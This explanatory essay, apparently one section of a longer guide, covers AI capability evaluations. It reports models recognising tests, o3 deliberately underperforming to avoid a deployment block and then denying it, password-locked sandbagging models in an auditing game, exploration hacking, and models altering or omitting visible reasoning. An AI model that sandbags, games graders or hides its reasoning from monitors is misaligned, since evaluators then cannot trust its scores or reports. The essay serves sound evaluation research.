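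Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, measured how often later OpenAI models stated that they were in an alignment test. Forkast, a trade news site, reported rates of 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and later 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

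These rates count only the cases where a model writes that it recognises a test. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised fewer tests than GPT-5.5, or it may have recognised as many and mentioned it less often.

Anthropic tried to get around this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which openly recognised a test about 13% of the time. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how the company looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. Features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. When the researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

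Even then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests accounted for only part of its improvement. Anthropic doubts that the model was trying to deceive anyone and suspects that noticing a test reminds it of its ethical principles. This would not be deliberate underperformance, but it would still make the test a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

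Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise, but they have to keep improving them because more capable models are better at spotting invented data and inconsistent tool responses. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Starting from real conversations seems to help. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, simulated use correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 categories with large changes, compared with 7 of 13 for deliberately challenging prompts, which is close to chance.

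### Why the error can go either way

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle in the middle of a long task, in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models behaved worse in the tests, although models might be expected to behave better when they know they are being watched.

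Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) compares how well models heeded warnings in tests and in real cases from de-identified Codex records. Their success rate was 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the tests. Their outputs mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

The purpose the model attributed to the test mattered more. The model succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which it correctly inferred that the test was about heeding warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which it thought it was being tested for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The mistake is understandable, since a warning in a file looks a lot like an instruction an attacker might have planted there, and a model that expects an attack will ignore it.

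This correlation may not be causal, because a model that is worse at reading situations might both misjudge the test and ignore the warning. So Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agent. Telling it that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or a wrong one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

A score on such a test therefore depends on both how the model behaves and what it guesses the test is for. If the model guessed the purpose correctly in 60% of attempts and guessed prompt injection in the other 40%, the rates above would give an overall score of about 46%. If the next model guessed correctly in 90% of attempts, it would score 57%, even if it treated warnings in real work exactly as the earlier model did.

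The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. OpenAI adds that models which did better on the test tended to do better in real use, so the test could still help to compare models even though it understated how well they all behaved.

The same thing could happen in a test of a dangerous skill. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into a simulated server. The model will probably work hard if it thinks the test measures skill, but it may stop at the first access control if it thinks the test measures whether it respects limits. The evaluator would then record a low score for hacking. She can check for this with little extra work by rerunning some tasks with a prompt that says the network is simulated, the test measures skill, and she wants the model's best effort. If the score rises, the original score was too low. If it doesn't, she has ruled out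 a misunderstanding, but the model could still be holding back on purpose, since the new prompt would give it no reason to stop doing so.

### The record of deliberate underperformance

Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can sandbag by adjusting their performance to resemble that of weaker systems. The study did not show that any model does this unprompted.

The best-documented case of a model underperforming without being given a goal or told to do badly is o3. In one of the alignment tests that OpenAI used, the model answered questions after learning that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. The o3 checkpoint from late in capability training underperformed in 1.7% of samples, and the released model did so in 10.8%. The model's reasoning about evaluations increased during training in this test, but not in a reversed version where a score *below*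 the threshold would block deployment. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that o3 also denied having underperformed when asked.

So safety training, which came between those two checkpoints, didn't remove the behaviour and may have made it more common. But the scenario gave o3 a reason to hold back, and ordinary capability tests don't. If a model deliberately failed a random 11% of its attempts, its success rate on single attempts would fall by only about a ninth, and its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts would hardly change. A model that deliberately failed every attempt at one kind of task would be far more dangerous, but o3's results aren't evidence that it does this.

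The evidence for newer models is thinner. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra found examples of sandbagging, but doesn't explain what prompted them. Mowshowitz suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of sandbagging on biology. OpenAI's own high-level biology tests showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra and two outside experts found the model weak at devising threats, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. He thinks the model recognised some of the tests and was less inclined to do well on them. That is possible, but different tests of the same model often give different results, and if the model was trying to hide its knowledge of biology, it must have failed to do so in Sequitur's tests. Training the model on a few good answers and retesting it would be more informative than comparing the scores.

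None of these cases shows a model concealing a dangerous ability in a real evaluation when nobody had given it a reason to. But current detection methods are weak, so the absence of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring.

### An auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that AISI and its collaborators ran to test how well evaluators can detect sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were password-locked to underperform unless the prompt contained a trigger, and the other three always performed at full capability. A blue team of similar size had to identify the locked models.

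A model counted as a sandbagger if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with its trigger than without it. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, hacking challenges and noughts and crosses. The red team also gave some of the models harmless quirks, because a method that flags every odd model is of little use. The blue team could also examine a small model it knew was trustworthy.

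After an easier trial game, the teams played the real one in two phases. In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read trajectories, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 correct demonstrations per test. The table shows the blue team's estimate of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

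| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger, on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger, on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign; sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign; a small model padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models in each phase, a different one each time. It falsely accused all three benign models in phase one and two of them in phase two. At the end of phase one it declared that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was sandbagging on many of the tests.

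That makes one correct verdict out of five, then two. Tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right 19% of the time, and two or fewer right half the time, so the game doesn't show that the methods were worse than guessing, and it gives no sign that they were better. The stated probabilities are probably exaggerated, since the rules required at least 90% confidence to score a detection. Five models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often such an audit would succeed.

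### What each method found

The simplest way to look for sandbagging is to read what the model writes. This worked fairly well in the trial game, where one sandbagger made mistakes that were obviously intentional. In the real game, the red team had trained Cedar to answer as a weaker model would, and the blue team could find nothing suspicious in its trajectories. The blue team found much more to suspect in Yew, a copy of the trusted small model with extra layers that did nothing. They expected a larger model to do better, so Yew's repetition of commands that had already failed looked like sandbagging.

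Training had built the underperformance into Cedar, so the model didn't need to reason about it. A model that had to work out when and how to fail might reveal this in its reasoning, but readers can't count on that. Financial Express reports how often models altered their visible reasoning when instructed to, for reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking did so in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. In some simulated attacks, GPT-6 Astra wrote no reasoning.

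Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the reasoning can be hard to interpret. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to mean whoever was grading the task, and OpenAI's researchers discovered this only by reading a lot of its reasoning. In a test of whether a model falsifies records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between late capability training and release, while misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing its other reasons down.

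Internal measurements avoid relying on the model's words. The blue team used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A linear probe computes

score = w · a + b

where a is a list of numbers describing the activity at one point in the text, and the weights w and the constant b come from training. The blue team trained its probes on true and false statements that the model processed after an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest character. On Cedar, the scores were clearly raised across many tests, which was correct and should have saved the blue team from its worst mistake. But the probes also reacted to harmless double negatives, and those trained on Oak failed the blue team's own checks. After seeing several such problems, it didn't trust the probes enough to act on the correct result.

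Cywiński and colleagues had more success with internal signals on a narrower problem. They trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it, and had another model guess the fact. Information from inside the trained model consistently improved the guesses, but writing the opening words of the trained model's answer and letting it continue worked better.

Adding noise relies on the idea that deliberate failure takes some machinery, which small random changes to the weights might disrupt. An ordinary model should then get worse, while a sandbagger might improve. The measure is

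improvement ratio = best score at any noise level ÷ score without noise

Taylor and colleagues tried adding noise after the game. On average, the score with noise was 1.09 times the score without it on tasks where a model was sandbagging, and 1.04 times on tasks where it performed well. A score of 40% would therefore rise to about 44% in the first case and 42% in the second. The difference was statistically significant, but far too small and irregular to judge a single model by. The ratio was around 2 in models that had only been told to underperform, so noise may work better against shallower kinds of sandbagging.

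An evaluator can also check whether a model's results on related tasks are consistent. If a model writes excellent software but can't find a simple flaw in a program, the gap is worth investigating. But honest models can have uneven abilities too. The small trusted model won or drew 97% of its games of noughts and crosses, far more than some much larger models, which made the larger models look as if they were sandbagging. The check can also miss sandbagging, as with Cedar, which held back so broadly that its results were consistent with each other.

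Prompting misled the blue team more than anything else. The team tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements in performance. Some benign models improved more than Cedar did, and different models responded to different prompts.

### Why fine-tuning is the main remedy

Training a model on one correct demonstration worked where all those prompts had failed. The blue team took a successful solution by a stronger model, trained one of the five models on it repeatedly, then retested that model. Cedar's scores on the tests where it had been sandbagging rose above the level it reached with its trigger. The blue team ran out of time before it could train Yew at all, or Oak on a hacking challenge. When the researchers later trained Oak on one, its score rose by about 35 points.

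The same training sometimes improved honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. Oak's gain was also larger than what it had been hiding, since its trigger raised its score by only 13 points. Fine-tuning is therefore much better for removing sandbagging than for proving it. Removal is enough for an upper-bound claim, because the evaluator wants the highest score the model can reach, and it helps if training also raises the score of an honest model that she had elicited poorly. She needs proof only if she wants to know whether the developer has a deceptive model.

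Demonstrations from a different kind of task don't always work. A single science demonstration raised Cedar's score on hacking challenges by 17 points, but demonstrations from other tests did not raise Oak's score on the one test where it held back. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not raise either model's score, so developers who rely on reduced-refusal models may underestimate what a model can do.

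Sometimes nobody can supply a good demonstration, and training a reasoning model to imitate another model's solution may disrupt how it reasons. The alternative is RL, but a model might be able to resist it.

A model could underperform so consistently that it never produces a good attempt for training to reward, which researchers call exploration hacking. The training run would look the same as one on a model that lacks the ability. A model could also perform well wherever it recognised training and keep sandbagging elsewhere.

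Taylor and colleagues raise these possibilities but didn't test them. The earlier experiments with password-locked models partly support them, since RL recovered nothing from a model that produced random text. Finke and colleagues also showed that a model trained to withhold answers can resist prompting and, in part, further training. In both cases, researchers built in the resistance. It is unknown whether a model could use its own reasoning to keep up such a strategy through training.

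An evaluator can make exploration hacking harder by first training the model on demonstrations, even mediocre ones, so that it makes real attempts before RL begins. She can also run RL on a few tasks she knows the model can do. If its score stays flat there too, she has reason to distrust a flat result on the dangerous task. Even if its score rises, the model could still be selectively holding back on the dangerous task, as Oak did.

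### Whether current models have a reason to hold back

Using an alignment assessment that found no sign of deceptive intent to justify skipping these checks is close to circular, because the assessment is itself a set of tests that the model may recognise. Alignment tests were the ones that o3 learned to recognise during its training. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception partly because it recognised the tests.

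Alignment training doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI points out that a model could get through such training by working out what the grader rewards, without adopting the intended motives. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples between late capability training and o3's release.

Current models probably have no lasting aim that underperforming would serve. In checkpoints from o3's training, OpenAI found no instance of the model taking on a malicious persona, even when it did something wrong. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, the model showed no sign of hidden malicious aims. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warning flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even when o3 had an explicit reason to hold back, it did so in only about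 one sample in ten.

This makes a coordinated attempt to hide a dangerous ability unlikely today, but scores can still understate a model's ability without any intent to hide it. Taylor and colleagues note that a developer could accidentally cause this through unlearning that hides knowledge without removing it, or through training that stops open refusals but leaves less obvious ones. A model can also underperform because it misunderstands the purpose of the test, as Hsu and Arnesen's agents did.

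Fine-tuning would reveal many of these failures whether or not the model was underperforming on purpose. In the auditing game, fine-tuning needed one good solution and a short training run, so a developer that has the weights and can write a demonstration saves very little work by assuming that its model is trying to do well. Outside evaluators who can't fine-tune the model usually have to make that assumption.

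## Reporting the result and judging what it supports

After checking for cheating, broken tasks and underperformance, an evaluator may have a score of 60% on 100 tasks. Readers need to know how much chance could have affected that score and what she did to get it.

### Error bars

The standard error is the typical size of a chance error. If the 100 tasks are independent draws from a large pool of similar tasks,

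standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.9 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 50% to 70%.

Tasks often come in groups, such as five repairs to the same code library, so the correction given earlier for groups of similar prompts applies here too. With 20 groups of five and a correlation of 0.5 within each group,

standard error = 4.9 × √(1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 8.5 points

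The interval now runs from 43% to 77%, because the 100 tasks carry only as much information as 33 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on Anthropic's models. The correct standard error was three times the simple one on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and almost twice the simple one on school mathematics problems translated into several languages.

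The simple formula fails when nearly every attempt has the same result. Twelve successes in twelve attempts gives a standard error of zero, so evaluators need an exact bound, like the 78% given earlier for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

### More runs or more tasks

Running the same tasks again is easier than building new ones, but it removes only part of the uncertainty. For n tasks with K attempts at each,

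variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ K) ÷ n

Running more attempts per task reduces the variance within tasks, which comes from chance on each attempt, but not the variance between tasks, which depends on the tasks that happened to be in the set. The table applies Miller's example to 100 pass/fail tasks, with the model's chance of passing spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks.

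| Attempts per task | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited | 2.9 |

One attempt at each of 400 tasks would give a standard error of 2.5 points, which is lower than unlimited attempts at 100 tasks would give. An evaluator who made ten attempts at each of the 100 tasks and treated them as 1,000 independent results would report a standard error of 1.6 points, half the correct figure.

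Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, doesn't remove the luck from its score either. If the model used to answer one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, it now always gets the first right and the second wrong. The luck moves into the choice of questions, where repeated runs can't reduce it, and the average score may shift as well.

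The variance between tasks matters only if the claim extends beyond the tasks tested. A developer can ignore it when checking whether a new checkpoint got worse on a fixed set of tasks, but not when estimating how well a model repairs software in general.

### Comparing two models task by task

Suppose model A solves 60 of the 100 tasks and model B solves 50. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 5.0²), or 7.0 points. The 95% interval for A's lead then runs from −4 to 24 points, so the evaluator couldn't say which model was better.

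But both models attempted the same tasks. If both solved 45, both failed 35, A alone solved 15 and B alone solved 5, then on 80 tasks there was no difference to explain. The standard error of the average difference per task is 4.4 points, and the interval runs from about 1 to 19. The same data now favour model A. In general,

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

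where r is the correlation between the two models' results. Models tend to find the same tasks hard, so r is usually positive, and Miller calls the improvement free. It requires results for every task, so developers who publish only totals prevent outsiders from making this comparison.

Many published rankings would fail such a test. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, reanalyses a public comparison of many models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Miller calculates that detecting a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time takes about 970 independent questions, even under favourable assumptions. With 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, the smallest difference detectable 80% of the time is about 13 points with one attempt per question and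 7.5 points with ten.

Sets of long agent tasks are usually smaller still. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

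Under Miller's assumptions, 122 pass/fail tasks with one attempt each would reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more. Agents' Last Exam gives partial credit, which usually varies less, so it can probably detect smaller ones. Excluding nine of Fable's tasks adds further uncertainty. If Fable scored 50% on the remaining 113, its score on all 122 could be anywhere from 46% to 54%. Comparing the models on the 113 tasks they share would remove the mismatch between their task sets. The cost comparison is less reliable because OpenAI compared Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting with Fable at its maximum. Fable at a lower setting might have scored nearly as well for much less money.

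### What a report has to state

Error bars account only for random variation. They don't reflect the effects of a poor scaffold, a small budget or a model that held back, so readers need enough detail to judge those effects themselves.

| Item | What readers need to know |
|---|---|
| Claim | The ability, the person or model it concerns, and whether the result is a lower or an upper bound |
| Model version | The checkpoint, and whether refusals and filters were on |
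| Access | What the evaluators could see and change, how long they had, and who reviewed the report |
| Scaffold | Prompts, tools and memory, with the code where possible |
| Budget | Tokens, time or money per attempt, the number of attempts, and whether scores were still rising at the limit |
| Elicitation effort | Changes tried, hours spent, the gain from the last few changes, and any fine-tuning |
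| Cheating and refusals | How many runs, how the evaluators found them, and the score under each way of counting them |
| Excluded runs | How many, why, and the score if they count as failures |
| Uncertainty | The number of tasks and groups, the standard error, and whether it covers the choice of tasks |
| What would change the conclusion | A result, technique or event that would show the claim to be wrong or out of date |

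The scaffold's code belongs on the list because small details in it can determine a result. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) checked their own audit of five safety benchmarks on two open models. They found that software details that don't show in the reported numbers could produce an audit's conclusions, and none of their own results met their standard for confirmation. The case study is small, but its finding should be believable to people who have debugged a scorer.

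*Audit Cards* (2025) examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Only 2 called for reports to disclose the auditors' access and resources, and 8 covered the integrity of the process.

### One system card against the list

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) handles the budget well by plotting performance against reasoning effort instead of giving a single score. Its health results show why readers need to know how the scorer works. On HealthBench, GPT-5.1 beats GPT-5.6 Sol 64.2 to 55.6 on the raw score. After OpenAI's correction for long answers, which tend to collect more marks, GPT-5.6 Sol leads 57.0 to 50.9. The card gives both scores, the average answer length and the size of the penalty, so readers can decide whether to accept the correction. The table has no standard errors.

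The card's forecast of harmful content is more ambitious. It predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will, on average, break OpenAI's content rules about as often in real use as GPT-5.5. This is a claim about propensity, so elicitation effort doesn't apply, but the rest of the list does. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. The card names the model, says which conversations OpenAI left out, and describes the statistical test. It also reports a useful check in which GPT-5.5 rewrote its own replies, and the simulated rates typically matched the real ones to within a factor of 1.2.

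The main text of that section doesn't state how many conversations OpenAI used, so readers can't tell how large a difference "about the same" rules out. OpenAI expects harassment in 8.6 of every 100,000 replies. If it compared 100,000 replies from each model, its test would miss a doubling of that rate about half the time. OpenAI also warns that the automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, which is what the forecast measures, but the main text gives no error rate for them.

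OpenAI reports two statistically significant changes, a rise in sexual content and a fall in bad responses about mental health. It used a lenient threshold (a 10% chance of a false alarm per category) and did not correct for testing several categories. With ten categories and no real changes, this approach would produce at least one false alarm up to 65% of the time. OpenAI discloses that it made no correction, so readers can allow for it. It also acknowledges that it couldn't fairly check the forecasts in its previous card because it had since changed its method.

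METR's report on the same model does better on the hardest item, because it gives the time horizon under three ways of handling cheating. But it doesn't give the token budget or the hours METR spent on elicitation, and both matter for a claim that the model is below a danger threshold.

The last item on the list is easy to leave out because it draws attention to what could be wrong. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings, a limitation that already applied when the card was published.

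### When a result expires

A model with fixed weights can become more dangerous after the evaluation. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) divides these capability gains into three kinds. Inference gains come from spending more computing power on each task. Systems gains come from scaffolds, tools and narrow fine-tuning. Asset gains come from combining the model with something its developer never had, such as a government's classified list of software flaws.

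Some of these gains are large. A technique for combining many attempts let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model match OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Once somebody publishes a good scaffold, anyone can copy it. Gains from assets are harder to judge because the few governments and companies that hold the assets rarely discuss them.

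Goemans and colleagues conclude that developers can't find a model's absolute limit before release. They recommend estimating what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, as in the reference-actor approach described earlier, and repeating the estimate when conditions change.

They don't say how long a result lasts, but a rough estimate follows from the safety margin. Suppose that improvements after release double an attacker's success rate every D months. Then

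months until retest = D × log₂(danger threshold ÷ upper bound from the test)

In the hypothetical cyber specification, the threshold was a 6.7% success rate per attempt, and 90 failures put the rate below 3.3%. One doubling would bring that bound to the threshold, so if the doubling time D is six months, the result lasts six months. With 300 failures, the upper bound would be 1%, which could double 2.7 times before reaching the threshold, and the result would last about 16 months. More initial testing therefore allows a longer interval before the next test. The evaluator should start the retest early enough to finish before the old result expires.

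Nobody has a good estimate of D, and progress isn't smooth. A jump like the one GPT-5.6 Sol made on ARC-AGI-3 with two changed settings would use up the six-month margin in a day. So the report should also name events that call for an immediate retest:

- a published scaffold or training method that clearly raises the model's score on a related public benchmark
- a fall in prices large enough to change what the attacker can afford
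- a decision to release the weights, sell fine-tuning or relax the safeguards
- a discovery that the tasks were broken, or that the model had been underperforming

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch for these events by following agent leaderboards, code repositories and social media. They also suggest forecasting the gains from extra computing power, which are the most predictable. A retest comes too late for an open-weight model, so the original margin has to last as long as people use the model.

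One objection is that the base model still limits what a system can do. Google's Big Sleep, an early system that found a previously unknown flaw in real software, combined a strong model with good tools, and a weak model with the same tools might have found nothing. Goemans and colleagues agree that the model remains important, but reply that cheap improvements let more people do harm even if the best possible performance doesn't improve. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if governments moved some responsibility from model developers to the companies that build on their models. That is a reason to be careful with their policy proposals, but it doesn't affect the argument about expiry, which would give developers more work.

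### Who checks the developer

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and its Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can comply. The Code asks signatories for elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misusers could achieve. It also asks them to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which, according to Charnock and colleagues, may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

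The United States relies mostly on voluntary pledges from AI companies. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document pledging to monitor their systems' capabilities and to have an independent evaluator assess their safety practices. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law yet requires third-party evaluations, and evaluators have no common rules for how they work with developers or what their reports include.

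Some evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which they disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. One disclosure concerns SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI agreed to allow five business days for the tests but allowed only four, and according to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio disclosed that it had reduced the scope of its assessment, so readers know to give less weight to a low score from those four days.

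Developers also have a say in what evaluators publish. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol only for confidential material, under an informal understanding, but it had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Some review is reasonable, since evaluators see trade secrets and sometimes details that would help attackers. But when a developer can block conclusions, readers can't tell whether an evaluator found nothing alarming or wasn't allowed to publish what she found. A contract could let the developer remove secrets while guaranteeing the evaluator's right to publish her overall verdict.

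Money and personal ties put subtler pressure on evaluators. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that free use of their models and its need for early access encourage a cordial relationship. It works in a building that also houses some AI company staff, and some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with such staff. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, while another part of Accenture's business promotes Anthropic's products. This access could give evaluators the time and information they need, but it doesn't make them more independent and may make them less so.

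Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. Excluding everyone with a connection would leave few people able to do the work. Disclosing these connections helps, but the imbalance between evaluator and developer comes mainly from the developer's power to decide who gets access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. An evaluator with a legal right to test a developer's next model could report unfavorable results about the current one without risking that access.

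### The gap between legal demands and possible evidence

Even an independent evaluator with plenty of time can't prove everything that governments ask about. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, compared laws and guidelines from around the world with the access that outside evaluators usually have. They call the difference the audit gap. In each of their seven main cases, the usual access was insufficient for at least one claim. Singapore's AI Verify came closest, because it breaks much of what it asks into separate, testable claims. California's SB-53, which relies on disclosure but still asks about catastrophic risks, did worst. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required third parties to judge whether a model was safe.

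These ratings are partly judgements about what access evaluators should be able to get, and the researchers checked only 4 of their 21 documents against the original text. Their central argument doesn't depend on the ratings. A model that hides an aim throughout a test gives the same answers as a model that never had the aim, so no number of answers can tell them apart. Tests can show that an ability is present, or measure bias, but they can't show that a hidden aim is absent.

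An upper bound on capability lies somewhere in between. Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests can often support narrow limits on what a model can do, but say that tests can't verify limits on catastrophic capability. This is partly because nobody can test every route to a catastrophe. Evidence for a limit also depends on whether the model was trying. The evaluator of the cyber claim can specify the attacker, budget and network, but 90 failures are weak evidence of a limit if the model failed deliberately. She has a remedy for this that doesn't exist for hidden aims, which is to fine-tune the model on good solutions and see whether its score rises, as the blue team did with Cedar.

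For hidden aims, Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. An evaluator would train a probe to detect the relevant property, disable the parts of the model that seem responsible to see whether the behaviour changes, and compare the model before and after safety training. They cite probes that caught at least 95% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. At those rates, if one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, about 99% of the probe's alarms are false. False alarms were also one reason the blue team ignored its probes' correct result on Cedar. To guard against such errors, Seth and Sankarapu want all three kinds of evidence to agree, and they suggest a voluntary trial whose results the evaluator would publish even if the method failed.

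Seth and Sankarapu want model testing to continue. A successful attack in a test is valid evidence whether or not the model has hidden aims, and a developer can act on it before release. Tests also catch ordinary failures that don't require a deceptive model, such as a jailbreak that works or a skill that nobody expected. Seth and Sankarapu want laws to separate claims that tests can support from claims that they can't, and to demand different evidence for each. If evidence from inside models also turns out to be unreliable, they think governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.
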